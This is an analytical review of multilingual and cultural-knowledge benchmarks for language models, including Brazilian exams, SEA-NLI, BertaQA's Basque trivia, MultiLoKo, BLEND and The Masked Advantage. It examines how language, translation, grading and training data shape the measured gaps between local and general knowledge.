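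The language of the answers may also matter. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to choose the better of two answers to MMLU questions, one correct and one incorrect, in 15 languages. Accuracy was lower in languages other than English, and the drop was generally larger in the humanities and social sciences than in STEM. Psychology, business and economics had some of the largest drops, and mathematics and engineering the smallest. Zhou and colleagues had removed questions whose options were only numbers or formulas, so those questions can't explain the difference.

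This is evidence that automatic graders are less reliable in the humanities outside English, but not that they are more lenient there, since a grader that makes more mistakes could just as well mark good answers down. The task is also nearly a two-option test, so part of the drop may have occurred because the models knew less in the other language. The problem is probably smaller in Portuguese than in Urdu, since accuracy was highest in European languages and lowest in African languages.

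Another concern is that Sabiá-4 graded its own answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that yes-or-no criteria don't prevent a grader from favoring its own work, even when a program can check the criteria objectively. Some graders were over 50% more likely to wrongly mark a criterion as met when the answer was their own. This casts doubt on Sabiá-4's overall score of 8.60, but it hardly affects the subject averages. If Sabiá-4 and the smaller model in its family, Sabiazinho-4, each received one undeserved point in history, the average for 21 models would rise by only 0.1.

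*Alvorada-Bench* (Godoy, 2025) tested 20 models on 4,515 multiple-choice questions from five Brazilian entrance exams. The models averaged 93.9% in history, geography, sociology and philosophy combined, and 62.7% in mathematics. Humanities scores were again higher, even though the exams have official answer keys and need no grader. Lenient grading of written answers therefore can't be the whole explanation.

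The size of that gap is less informative. About 19% of the questions come from two engineering schools with especially hard exams, which probably lowers the mathematics average. The exams are also public, and some date back to 1981, so the models may have seen many of the answers. Reasoning models had largely closed the gap, with OpenAI's o3 scoring 93.8% in mathematics. Godoy also compares the models with Brazilian students on the 2024 national exam, which the Sri Lankan and Urdu studies do not do for their own students. All 20 models beat the student average in the humanities, languages and natural sciences, but the weakest, GPT-4.1 Nano, fell below it in mathematics.

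### Southeast Asian culture

The Brazilian questions mix local and general knowledge, but in *SEA-NLI*, Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models only on topics from eight Southeast Asian countries. Each item has two sentences, and the model decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, the statement that Dan bought bedding contradicts the statement that he bought a Golden Pillow at a Thai fruit stall, because Golden Pillow is a variety of durian.

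The benchmark reports F1, which combines precision *P* (how often a model is right when it uses a label) and recall *R* (how many of the items with that label it finds):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The published score averages F1 over the three labels, weighted by how common each one is. On the harder items, in regional languages, models averaged about 72 to 78 out of 100 on musical instruments, cuisine and landmarks, but only 58 to 62 on the topics of regional languages and "science and technology".

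That last category has little to do with school science. Its topics include Singtel, a telecommunications company in Singapore, and Kompas, an Indonesian newspaper. The result is therefore not evidence about physics or chemistry, but it shows that questions about local companies can be harder for models than questions about local music or food. Perhaps people have written more about Thai dishes and famous temples, including in English, than about regional businesses. The hard set has only 717 items across ten categories, so small differences between categories mean little.

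Chomphooyod and colleagues attribute most errors to missing cultural knowledge, since models often failed an item in both English and the regional language. But models would also fail a faulty item in both languages. When the researchers told Google's Gemma 3 27B which culture was involved and gave it a summary of the topic, its F1 in regional languages rose from 87.2 to 90.0 on the ordinary items but only from 76.9 to 77.6 on the hard ones. If missing facts caused the errors, the summary should have helped more on the hard items, unless it left out the facts they required.

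Some hard items may have debatable labels. A program rewrote items until two simpler models got them wrong, which tends to favor ambiguous items, although native speakers reviewed the results and corrected some labels. In one case, the paper treats wearing a Scout uniform to a Sunday ordination in Thailand as a contradiction because it would be unusual. The model answered that the first sentence neither supports nor excludes it, which seems reasonable. Asking models to reason step by step made them choose this neutral label more often and usually didn't improve their scores.

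### What the reversals rule out

On the Brazilian exams, both weak and strong language models did better in history than in mathematics, so models are not always worse at the humanities than at science. The order is the same on the multiple-choice exams, which don't need an automatic grader.

Local questions are also unlikely to be difficult simply because they are local, since models scored above average on the questions that needed Brazilian knowledge. *SEA-NLI* adds that scores can vary widely among local topics, and that questions about a humanities topic such as music can be easier than questions about a technology company. Missing knowledge could still be the cause of the Urdu gap. Brazilian history is a common school subject in a language with a lot of text online, while there is probably far less text on the finer points of Urdu poetry.

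## Basque trivia: testing whether training data is missing

If models do badly on Urdu poetry because their training data contains too little about it, then training a model on more local text should raise its score on local questions. *BertaQA* (Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Basque, the language of a region on the border of Spain and France. The paper assembled 4,756 trivia questions, half about Basque topics and half about the wider world, and compared models before and after further training on Basque text.

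### The same subjects, local and worldwide

The questions came from public Basque-language sources that had already sorted them by subject, difficulty and whether they were local. Professional translators produced an English version and left out questions that required knowledge of the Basque language. Each question has three options, so random guessing scores 33.3% on average.

Each of the eight categories has about 300 local and 300 world questions. In music and dance, a local question asks where the *dantzari* dance originated, and a world question asks who wrote the soundtrack for the James Bond series. In science and technology, a local question asks which town in the province of Biscay people associate with dynamite, and a world question asks for the scientific name of color blindness.

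BertaQA can be used to compare not only music with science, as in any domain split, but also Basque music with world music and Basque science with world science, which changes the locality while keeping the subject the same. The Basque and world halves have nearly the same number of questions in each category, so the subject mix cannot hide or reverse the difference between them, as it did in the full set of labeled MMLU questions.

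| Model | Local, in English | World, in English | Local, in Basque | World, in Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.2% | 91.7% | 69.5% | 89.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 71.9% | 91.9% | 71.3% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 59.6% | 84.7% | 57.4% | 82.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.1% | 82.4% | 47.3% | 66.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 49.2% | 77.7% | 37.4% | 54.2% |

Every model did worse on local questions than on world questions, by an average of 26.7 points in English. After correcting for lucky guesses, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy was about 58% on local questions and 88% on world questions. Weak Basque cannot explain the gap, since it appears in English, the language these models handle best. The gap was almost the same size in Basque for the two strongest models. It was smaller in Basque for Llama 2, but only because the model was so poor at Basque that it lost most of its lead on world questions.

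The results by category, again in English, show how little the subject matters by itself.

| Category | GPT-4 Turbo, local | GPT-4 Turbo, world | Claude 3 Opus, local | Claude 3 Opus, world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society and traditions | 83.0% | 92.3% | 85.5% | 93.3% |
| Geography and history | 77.7% | 90.0% | 69.3% | 92.7% |
| Culture and art | 76.6% | 96.9% | 76.6% | 96.5% |
| Science and technology | 76.0% | 90.9% | 79.8% | 91.2% |
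| Basque and literature | 75.4% | 86.1% | 77.7% | 89.0% |
| Sports and leisure | 70.3% | 93.1% | 68.2% | 91.4% |
| Cinema and shows | 65.1% | 95.0% | 68.1% | 94.7% |
| Music and dance | 52.9% | 89.7% | 49.8% | 86.3% |

On world questions, both models did better in art and cinema than in science. On local questions, science was in the upper half of the table but never first. If the local and world questions were pooled, GPT-4 Turbo would score about 84% in science and 72% in music. Nearly all of that difference comes from questions on Basque music and dance, since the two subjects are only 1.2 points apart on the world questions. A reader who saw only the pooled scores could mistake the difference for a general weakness in music.

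The drop in score on local questions varies by subject, however. GPT-4 Turbo lost 9 points on Basque society and traditions but 37 on Basque music and dance. Many of the dance questions ask which village a dance or dance company comes from, and few web pages are likely to mention that. The society questions include some about government institutions, which have official websites and regular news coverage. The local science questions are also mostly about places and institutions, such as the location of a museum of medical history, so they test little knowledge of physics or chemistry in Basque.

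### Whether the local questions are harder

The design matches questions by subject but not by how obscure the facts are. One local sports question is where the pelota champion Julian Retegi was born, with three small places, Areso, Eratsun and Eraso, as the options. Its counterpart is which country has won the most football World Cups. A fairer match might be the birthplace of a foreign champion in an equally small sport.

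The difficulty labels only partly rule out that the local questions are simply harder. GPT-4 Turbo scored lower on easy local questions (80.1%) than on hard world questions (87.4%). But whoever wrote the labels may have had Basque players in mind, who would find local questions easier than other people would, and there are no human scores to check this against.

Some answer keys are also doubtful. Etxaniz and colleagues took 50 local questions that both GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus had missed and searched the web for the answers. They found 15 answers easily and 19 with more effort, and could not confirm the other 16. (These counts come from the labels on the individual questions. The totals in the paper's text add up to 60.) Some of the 16 had gone out of date, such as the broadcast time of a television program. One of the 50 questions is about the number of echidna species, which has nothing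 to do with the Basque Country.

If all 16 unconfirmed keys were wrong, and wrong keys caused the same share of GPT-4 Turbo's other local errors, they would account for about 9 points of its 19.5-point gap. The true figure is probably much lower. Both models are especially likely to get a faulty question wrong, which makes it more likely to end up in the sample, and the world questions must have some faulty keys too.

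### What happened when models read more Basque

Etxaniz and colleagues next tested Latxa, a family of models made by further training Meta's Llama 2 on Basque text. The text came mostly from news sites and other web pages and was not chosen to match the quiz. Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) later repeated the experiment in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* with the newer Llama 3.1, using about 4.3 million Basque documents together with English instructions. The table gives the scores on the English version of the questions.

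| Starting model | Local, before | Local, after | World, before | World, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.5% | 47.7% | 64.3% | 53.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 43.6% | 56.6% | 70.4% | 67.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 49.2% | 62.6% | 77.7% | 73.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.0% | 74.7% | 85.5% | 88.5% |

Training on Basque text about Basque topics also improved the models' answers to questions about those topics in English, although Latxa did slightly better still when the questions were in Basque. The Llama 2 models became worse at world questions in English, presumably because the new training overwrote some of what they had learned earlier. The 70B version of Llama 3.1 did not become worse at them, so the loss is avoidable. Its gap between local and world questions fell from 28.5 points to 13.8.

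Most evidence that missing training data lowers scores is correlational. Models do worse in languages with less text, but those languages also differ in script, grammar and the quality of their exams. The Basque comparison provides causal evidence because it keeps the questions and the starting model the same and changes only the training. The gain on local questions must therefore come from the additional training.

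The training could also have raised the score by improving the model's Basque, or because the quiz itself was among the web pages. Better Basque cannot explain a gain on English questions. A leak is harder to exclude, because the original sources have gone offline and older copies could survive in web archives. Etxaniz and colleagues searched for some questions word for word and found none. Stronger evidence against a leak is that the local and world questions came from the same sources, so a leak should have raised both scores, but the Llama 2 models' world score in English fell.

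Sainz and colleagues also trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on different materials, which provides a useful control. They trained one version on the Basque documents and another only on instructions and answers that Llama had generated in English and a Basque-trained model had translated into Basque. The translated material teaches the language but contains hardly anything about the Basque Country.

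| Added training | Basque grammar test | Local questions, in English | World questions, in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 50.5% | 77.5% |
| Translated instructions | 83.7% | 47.9% | 75.4% |
| Basque documents | 92.7% | 63.2% | 77.1% |

The instructions improved the model's grammar by 14 points but did not improve its local knowledge. The documents improved both. The comparison is imperfect because the documents contained about seven times as much text, but more training on the same translated instructions is very unlikely to have taught the model where a village dance comes from. The Sinhala model *HelaLM-4B*, whose writing improved much more than its exam score, may also have been trained on text that lacked local knowledge, like the version trained on instructions.

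The gains differed greatly between subjects. Training Llama 2 70B on Basque text raised its scores in English by 31 points in local literature, 22 in cinema and shows, and 12 in science, but only 10 in music and dance and 4 in geography and history. Perhaps news sites write more about Basque books and television than about traditional dances. The trained model scored 76.4% on Basque literature, about the same as GPT-4 Turbo's 75.4%, despite scoring far lower on questions about the rest of the world. Its world literature score also rose by 10 points, which contradicts the paper's statement that the untrained model was better on world questions in every category.

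The experiment leaves some things open:

- Nobody checked which answers were in the documents, so it is unclear whether a given correct answer came from a page about that fact.
- The training may have supplied new facts, or it may have made half-learned ones easier to recall. A test like the one Calderon and colleagues used, which supplies the passage that originally led up to a fact, could tell these apart.
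- The remaining gap of 14 points could be due to facts that the Basque web doesn't mention either, to questions that are harder in general, or to faulty keys.
- Both studies used Llama models and one culture. Whether more Urdu text would do the same for Urdu poetry is a separate question.

A French comparison supports the same conclusion, but the evidence is much weaker. *MSQA* (2026) reports that CroissantLLM, a small model built for French, answered 13.1% of the questions correctly on a French-focused test, compared with 3.6% for Alibaba's Qwen3 model of the same size. Different companies built the two models with different data and methods, so French training text is only one of many possible reasons for the gap.

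### Rewriting prompts for another culture

Where local text is scarce, developers often translate English training examples instead. *The Art of Asking* (Mora, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether adapting the examples to the local culture works better. The researchers translated real users' English prompts into 12 European languages, with up to 10,000 prompts per language. Google's Gemma 3 27B then made the wording more natural and replaced foreign references with local ones. For example, a question about Thanksgiving dishes became a question about Christmas in Germany. Gemma also wrote the answers, and the researchers trained a 7B model from Cohere on the adapted prompts and answers.

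Compared with training on plain translations, the adapted prompts raised accuracy on the culturally sensitive items of Global-MMLU from 60.5% to 67.0%, and on the agnostic items from 67.7% to 70.0%. (Accuracy on the benchmark as a whole rose from 52.5% to 57.9%. These figures are lower than those for either subset, so the subsets presumably cover a different selection of questions or languages.)

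Like the Basque result, this one shows a large gain on cultural questions and a small one elsewhere. The gain is useful in practice, but it is weak evidence about missing cultural facts. Global-MMLU's culturally sensitive items are mostly about the United States, and a prompt about a German Christmas cannot teach a model American history. The adapted prompts also raised scores on school mathematics by almost 10 points, and making prompts harder instead of more local worked equally well on a set of local exams. The adapted examples were probably better training material in general, perhaps because they made the model more fluent in languages it had barely seen.

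### How often a model has to see a fact

The Basque results fit earlier findings about rare facts. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on a question correlated strongly with the number of training documents that mentioned the relevant person, place or thing. The same year, Mallen and colleagues found that models reliably recalled facts only about popular subjects.

More recently, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured how recall depends on both the amount of text and the size of the model. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from fields with millions of publications to some with fewer than 50. A program then checked the title, authors, year and other details of each reference against library databases. For 16 models of known size, the quality of the references, on a scale from 0 to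 1, approximately followed the formula

quality = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*α* log₁₀ *N* + *β* log₁₀ *S* + *γ*))),

where *N* is the number of parameters in the model, *S* is the number of publications on the topic, and the Greek letters are constants fitted to the data. Size and number of publications together accounted for 60% of the variation in quality. In the middle of the range, ten times as many publications raised quality by about 0.08, while ten times as many parameters raised it by about 0.22 in the Llama family. A topic with a thousandth of the literature is therefore at a disadvantage roughly as large as that of a model with a tenth of the parameters. Sainz and colleagues put the amount of Basque in a large public archive of the web at about a thousandth of the amount of English, although a slope for scholarly references need not hold for trivia.

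Smith and colleagues attribute the curve to interference between facts. A model learns far more facts than it can keep fully separate, so they overlap and interfere with one another. Each additional mention strengthens a fact, and a larger model has more room, which reduces the interference. If *D* is the number of independent dimensions available for facts, the typical overlap between two facts is about 1/√*D*, so a fact half as strong needs a model with four times as many dimensions to stand out. The data are consistent with this account but do not prove it, and the number of publications is only a proxy for what was in the models' training data.

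The curve is flat at both ends and steep in the middle, which may explain an odd pattern in BertaQA. The gap between local and world questions widened from 22.8 to 28.5 points between the smallest and largest Llama 2 models, but narrowed from 27.3 to 19.5 between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. Scores on both kinds of question rose in both cases, so a widening gap doesn't mean that a model has become worse at local knowledge. World scores improved first, and local scores began to catch up once world scores were near their ceiling.

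*Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) offers a related explanation, arguing that later documents tend to erase rare facts because ordinary training adjusts all of a model's parameters at every step, on very different documents. The paper proposes adding blocks of parameters that change only when the model trains on similar text, which protects the facts stored in them.

How often a fact appears in the training data may matter even after a model has learned it, since Calderon and colleagues found that models have the most trouble recalling rare facts. More documents could help by giving the model different ways to recall the same fact. Developers can check whether a fact is missing by searching their own training data. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes such an investigation, which began after a small model with web search did much better on short factual questions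 than a larger model without it. The facts were evidently online, so the developers looked into whether the documents were missing from the training data or the model had failed to learn from them. They then treated factual web pages as a separate part of that data. Outside researchers usually cannot search the training data, because most companies keep it private.

### Local questions in 31 languages

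BertaQA covers one small region, while *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) has 500 local questions in each of 31 languages, including English. Its topics come from the 6,000 most visited Wikipedia pages in each language, excluding those that annotators considered globally known. Native speakers wrote short-answer questions, and two other people answered each one to check it. Models are given no answer options and must match an accepted answer exactly.

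The best of 11 models, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged 34.4%, just ahead of Llama 3.1 405B at 34.3% and GPT-4o at 34.0%. GPT-4o scored almost 49 points higher in its best language than in its worst. Exact matching understates some models' scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got only 4.8% on the English questions because it did not give its answers in a form the program could read.

Half of the questions in each language come from the more visited pages and half from the less visited ones. The models averaged 24% on the first half and 21% on the second. A copy of Wikipedia normally contains each article once, however many people read it, so Hupkes and Bogoychev suggest that models may learn many of these facts elsewhere. That would fit the link between frequency and recall, because popular topics appear on more websites. Less visited pages may also produce harder questions.

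Hupkes and Bogoychev also translated the English questions into the other languages. The English questions are local too, but to English-speaking countries, so this comparison differs from BertaQA's. For the three best models, the average difference between a language's own questions and the translated ones was less than one point, though in individual languages it was as large as 22 points in one direction and 17 in the other. So a language's own questions were not consistently harder than questions local to English-speaking countries. The language of the question also affects this result, and *Gold vs. Translation* points out that MultiLoKo describes such gaps without separating their causes.

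Newer models have improved on at least part of the test. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) reports scores of 65.2 for GPT-5 and 60.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the English questions and their translations. These scores are not comparable with the earlier average of 34.4%, which covers questions from all 31 languages. GPT-5's score is hard to reconcile with *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026), which uses the same English questions and still describes even the best models' accuracy as very low.

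The most recent BertaQA scores for leading commercial models appear to be those of Sainz and colleagues, who used the Basque version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 80.5% of the local questions and 93.5% of the world questions correctly, and GPT-4o answered 74.8% and 91.0%. The 70B model with additional Basque training scored 77.7% and 87.4%, so it beat GPT-4o on the local questions but not on the world questions.

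## Thirteen languages: separating language skill from cultural knowledge

The Basque trivia questions about local topics were hard for models in both English and Basque. In other tests, the language of a question matters a great deal. Although models generally handle English best, they often answer questions about Spain or Korea better in Spanish or Korean.

*BLEND* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) collected 500 questions about food, sport, family, education, holidays and work, such as what snack preschool children usually eat. People from 16 countries and regions answered them, usually five per question. A model's answer counts as correct if it contains any of the answers these people gave. On average, models answered questions about Spain, Mexico and China better in Spanish or Chinese than in English. They did better in English on questions about Azerbaijan, West Java and Ethiopia, where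 the local languages (Azerbaijani, Sundanese and Amharic) have much less digital text.

In *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026) extended the test to more places and found the same division. The first four rows of the table show GPT-4's scores on the original test, and the other rows show GPT-4.1's scores on the extended version.

| Questions about | Local language | Score in local language | Score in English | Difference |
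|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Korean | 81.0% | 69.7% | +11.3 |
| Spain | Spanish | 79.0% | 67.9% | +11.1 |
| China | Chinese | 77.3% | 70.9% | +6.4 |
| Azerbaijan | Azerbaijani | 62.1% | 64.6% | −2.6 |
| Japan | Japanese | 66.4% | 54.0% | +12.4 |
| France | French | 78.6% | 67.4% | +11.2 |
| Basque Country | Basque | 46.0% | 53.6% | −7.6 |
| Morocco | Arabic | 31.2% | 43.4% | −12.2 |
| Ireland | Irish | 41.0% | 60.0% | −19.0 |

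Some of these differences may come from the marking. A program reduces the words of each answer to their basic forms and compares them with a list, which works less well in some languages than in others. When one team had people re-mark its system's Persian answers, they rated its accuracy 18 points higher than the program had. *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (Ying, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of questions to test eight models. Compared with their scores in English, the models averaged 8.8 points higher in Chinese on questions about China, 15.7 points higher in Indonesian on questions about Indonesia, and about one point lower in Persian on questions about Iran, though the Persian result could easily be a marking error.

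Even with perfect marking, each difference would combine two effects. A model may read Irish badly, which lowers its score in Irish whatever the subject. It may also recall some facts about Ireland more easily in Irish because it learned them from Irish text. If the first effect is larger, the second can't be seen in the scores.

### The three gaps

*The Masked Advantage* tries to separate language skill from cultural knowledge for 79 models and 13 languages, from Chinese and French to Nepali and Telugu. The researchers used culturally agnostic questions to measure how well a model handles each language, then subtracted that result from the model's result on culturally sensitive questions.

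The agnostic questions are the 2,058 MMLU items that Singh and colleagues' annotators labeled agnostic, in English and in translation. The sensitive questions come from native benchmarks, including exams in Chinese, Arabic, Greek and Korean, and native speakers kept only those that require local knowledge. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 translated these into English, native speakers rated every translation, and the researchers discarded any rated less than good. Each sensitive question begins with the name of the country in both the original and the English version. In Lin and colleagues' test, translation into English may have removed that clue. Models answered without reasoning.

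The researchers did not subtract raw percentages. They used the Rasch model, which is the difficulty formula from educational testing with *a* fixed at 1:

P(correct) = σ(θ − *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*)).

Here θ is ability and *b* is the difficulty of the question. For each of the 13 languages, a model has four abilities: on agnostic questions in the local language and in English, and on sensitive questions in the local language and in English. A question has the same difficulty in both languages. As in the calculation for the Urdu exams, θ − *b* equals ln(P / (1 − P)), the log-odds of a correct answer, so when one subtracts a model's result in English from its result in the local language on the same question, *b* cancels and only the difference between two abilities remains. The paper defines three such differences:

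- GlobalGap = θ(agnostic, local language) − θ(agnostic, English)
- LocalGap = θ(sensitive, local language) − θ(sensitive, English)
- KnowledgeGap = LocalGap − GlobalGap

GlobalGap is meant to measure language proficiency alone. LocalGap also includes any advantage the local language has for recalling local facts, and KnowledgeGap is meant to isolate that advantage.

For Chinese, the average GlobalGap was −0.44 and the average LocalGap was +0.48, so the KnowledgeGap was 0.48 − (−0.44) = +0.92. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering a question about China correctly in English. If its weaker Chinese were the only difference, its chance in Chinese would be σ(−0.44), or 39%. With the average LocalGap, it would be σ(0.48), or 62%.

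### An advantage in almost every language

GlobalGap averaged −0.79. It was negative for nearly every combination of model and language, and never positive. A model with a 60% chance of answering correctly in English has odds of 1.5 to 1. Multiplying these by exp(−0.79), about 0.45, gives odds of 0.68 to 1, or a chance of about 40%. So an average model that starts at 60% loses about 20 percentage points on questions that require no local knowledge, simply because they are in another language.

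LocalGap was positive for some languages and negative for others, and averaged close to zero. KnowledgeGap was positive in 98% of the combinations. The table groups the languages by how much digital text and other material they have, from level 1 (little) to level 4 (a lot).

| Level | Languages | GlobalGap | LocalGap | KnowledgeGap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | +0.95 |
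| 2 | Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | +0.70 |
| 3 | Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | +0.68 |
| 4 | Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | +0.77 |

Both GlobalGap and LocalGap improve as the amount of material increases, which would explain why the earlier studies disagreed. In French or Chinese, the loss from weaker proficiency is small enough for the advantage on local facts to show, but in Nepali the loss hides it. KnowledgeGap has no clear relation to the amount of material, with a correlation of −0.30 across the 13 languages.

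The evidence does not fully support the paper's conclusion that models mostly have the cultural knowledge and that weak results in a local language come largely from poor proficiency. The 98% figure is weaker evidence than it seems because all 79 models answered the same questions in the same translations, so a fault in the test would affect almost every combination at once. Some languages also have very few sensitive questions (73 for Japanese and 75 for Polish), so a single model's LocalGap in these languages could have a standard error of up to about 0.3.

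### Translation in opposite directions

The agnostic questions were originally in English, and the sensitive ones were originally in the local languages. Translation can therefore lower the local-language score on the first set and the English score on the second. Let *p* be the true difference in proficiency, *a* the true advantage of the local language for local facts, *t*₁ the loss from translating agnostic questions into the local language, and *t*₂ the loss from translating sensitive questions into English. Then

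GlobalGap = *p* − *t*₁

LocalGap = *p* + *a* + *t*₂

KnowledgeGap = *a* + *t*₁ + *t*₂.

Both losses increase KnowledgeGap, so it could be positive even if *a* were zero. Leaked questions would also increase it, since a model is more likely to have seen an MMLU question in English and a Chinese exam question in Chinese than in translation.

The native speakers' ratings put some limit on how large *t*₂ can be. Before the weak translations were removed, the share with serious errors ranged from none in Telugu to 7% in Nepali. But a person who knows the original may rate a translation as faithful despite an unfamiliar spelling of a local name. It is debatable whether such a spelling is a translation fault, because if a model can answer questions about a Greek dance only when its name is in Greek letters, that knowledge really is easier to reach in Greek. There was no similar new check on the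 agnostic questions, so *t*₁ could be larger. In Hupkes and Bogoychev's test, the three best models scored an average of 4 to 6 points lower with machine translations than with human ones.

A fairer comparison would translate both sets in the same direction. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) provides one, with more than 220,000 exam questions in 91 languages. All of them, including the mathematics and physics questions, come from local sources, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 translated them into English. GPT-5.5 also sorted the questions by the kind of knowledge they require, and agreed with human annotators on 76% of a sample. Some questions are agnostic, meaning they require no regional knowledge. A second group concerns facts about a region that English reference works also cover, such as major historical events. A third concerns facts found mainly in local sources, such as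 folk practices and traditional instruments. A fourth group, left out here, has questions whose answers vary by country, such as speed limits. Each table cell gives the score in the original language, then the score in English.

| Model | Agnostic | Widely documented | Mainly in local sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1% / 75.5% | 86.4% / 81.7% | 75.2% / 63.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% / 76.0% | 86.1% / 82.5% | 72.5% / 63.4% |
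| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0% / 76.0% | 83.3% / 82.2% | 67.0% / 60.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 72.1% / 73.2% | 79.4% / 80.4% | 62.5% / 55.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.7% / 66.8% | 65.4% / 73.0% | 45.3% / 45.6% |

Gemini scored 5.6 points lower in English even on the agnostic questions. Gemini is unlikely to be worse at English than at 91 other languages on average, so probably either the translations lost information or Gemini's training data included some of the original questions.

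Converting these averages to log-odds and subtracting gives a rough KnowledgeGap. For facts found mainly in local sources, it averages +0.26 for the four commercial models, about a third of the 0.75 average in *The Masked Advantage*. For widely documented facts, it is only +0.04. The comparison is loose because the two studies differ in languages, models and questions, but it suggests that a large part of the 0.75 came from translating the two sets in opposite directions.

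The remaining +0.26 is consistent with a real advantage, because a model should recall a fact best in the language in which it is mostly written about. The names in such facts are also the hardest to translate, so the +0.26 may still be too high. It could be too low if the agnostic questions include some on grammar, which may make little sense in English.

Two other studies support a real advantage for asking local questions in their original language. *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025) also translated every question into English. In English, most models did better on general questions but generally worse on questions specific to one language. Hupkes and Bogoychev had people translate local questions into English, and scores for most languages were still higher in the original. The difference was about 6 points for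 Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B. The advantage therefore remains even when careful human translation reduces translation errors, although that comparison has no agnostic questions as a control.

### What the Rasch model cannot adjust for

The sensitive questions may be harder than the agnostic ones, and the researchers chose the Rasch model partly to correct for this. But they can't use it to compare the difficulty of the two sets, because the sets share no questions and the Rasch model estimates each language model's abilities separately for each set.

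Suppose a sensitive question has a difficulty of 0.5, and a model's ability on sensitive questions is 1.0 in Chinese and 0.5 in English. The model's chances of answering correctly are σ(0.5), or 62%, in Chinese and σ(0), or 50%, in English. If we add 2 to the difficulty of every sensitive question and to every model's ability on them, the question's difficulty becomes 2.5 and the abilities become 3.0 and 2.5, but the chances stay the same. The scores fit both versions equally well, although the second has much more able models and much harder questions.

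The paper sets the average difficulty of all questions to zero, but the difficulty of one set can still rise if the other falls enough to compensate. Assuming that a model has the same ability on both sets would fix the scale, but it would also rule out a gap in local knowledge from the start. Any such gap would instead appear as greater difficulty in the sensitive questions.

This problem does not affect KnowledgeGap. In the example, LocalGap is 0.5 in both versions because the added constant cancels when one ability is subtracted from the other. KnowledgeGap does depend on a second assumption, that a change of language shifts the log-odds by the same amount on hard questions as on easy ones.

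The scores Etxaniz and colleagues published for Llama 2 70B show how badly this can fail. Moving from English to Basque lowered the model's accuracy from 77.7% to 54.2% on world questions and from 49.2% to 37.4% on local questions about the Basque Country. With the world questions as the control, GlobalGap is −1.08, LocalGap is −0.48 and KnowledgeGap is +0.60, apparently a strong advantage for Basque. Yet after correction for lucky guesses, the share of world questions the model could answer fell by about half, from 67% to 31%, and the share of local questions fell by three quarters, from 24% to 6%. LocalGap was smaller only because local scores were already close to the guessing floor of 33%.

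Claude 3 Opus, which was far better at reading Basque, has a KnowledgeGap of only +0.10 by the same calculation. *The Masked Advantage* excludes any model that scored 35% or less on any set, but with four options, a score of 35% is only about 13% after correcting for guessing. This may be one reason KnowledgeGap was largest in Telugu and Nepali, where models had the most trouble with the language. The agnostic questions also probably lost more in translation into those languages.

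Guessing isn't the only cause. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for figures such as birth rates in Nigeria, Britain and the United States, without giving answer options. Average accuracy on Britain and the United States fell from about 50% in English to 27% in Yorùbá, a Nigerian language. On Nigeria it fell from 20% to 11%. Accuracy in Yorùbá was a little over half of accuracy in English in both cases, so Yorùbá offered hardly any advantage for facts about Nigeria. The Rasch calculation nonetheless gives a KnowledgeGap of about +0.3. Afolabi and colleagues write that language reduces accuracy most where a model "has knowledge to lose".

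### Models built in the region

Comparing models on the same questions avoids most of these problems, since every model gets the same translations. *The Masked Advantage* compares models built in a region with all other models. GlobalGap in the table can be calculated from the other two figures.

| Models and language | GlobalGap | LocalGap | KnowledgeGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models, in Chinese | −0.37 | +1.07 | +1.44 |
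| Other models, in Chinese | −0.46 | +0.28 | +0.74 |
| Emirati models, in Arabic | −0.43 | +0.82 | +1.25 |
| Other models, in Arabic | −0.77 | −0.12 | +0.65 |
| French models, in French | −0.35 | +0.70 | +1.05 |
| Other models, in French | −0.37 | +0.38 | +0.75 |

Relative to English, the Chinese and French models had almost no advantage over other models on agnostic questions in their own language, but they had a much larger one on sensitive questions. Neither general proficiency nor translation can explain that difference. The most likely cause is that their developers trained them on more local text, though the developers may also have collected more local exam sites, including the answers. The groups are small, with only two Emirati and three French models. Two models built for European languages in general had no larger KnowledgeGap than the rest.

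*BLEND* shows a similar pattern in its raw scores. In the local languages, Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B scored 9 points below GPT-4 on questions about Spain and 17 below on Ethiopia, but one point above it on China. Naver's Korean model HyperCLOVA X scored 38 points below GPT-4 on Algeria, but only 2 below on South Korea and almost 3 above on North Korea.

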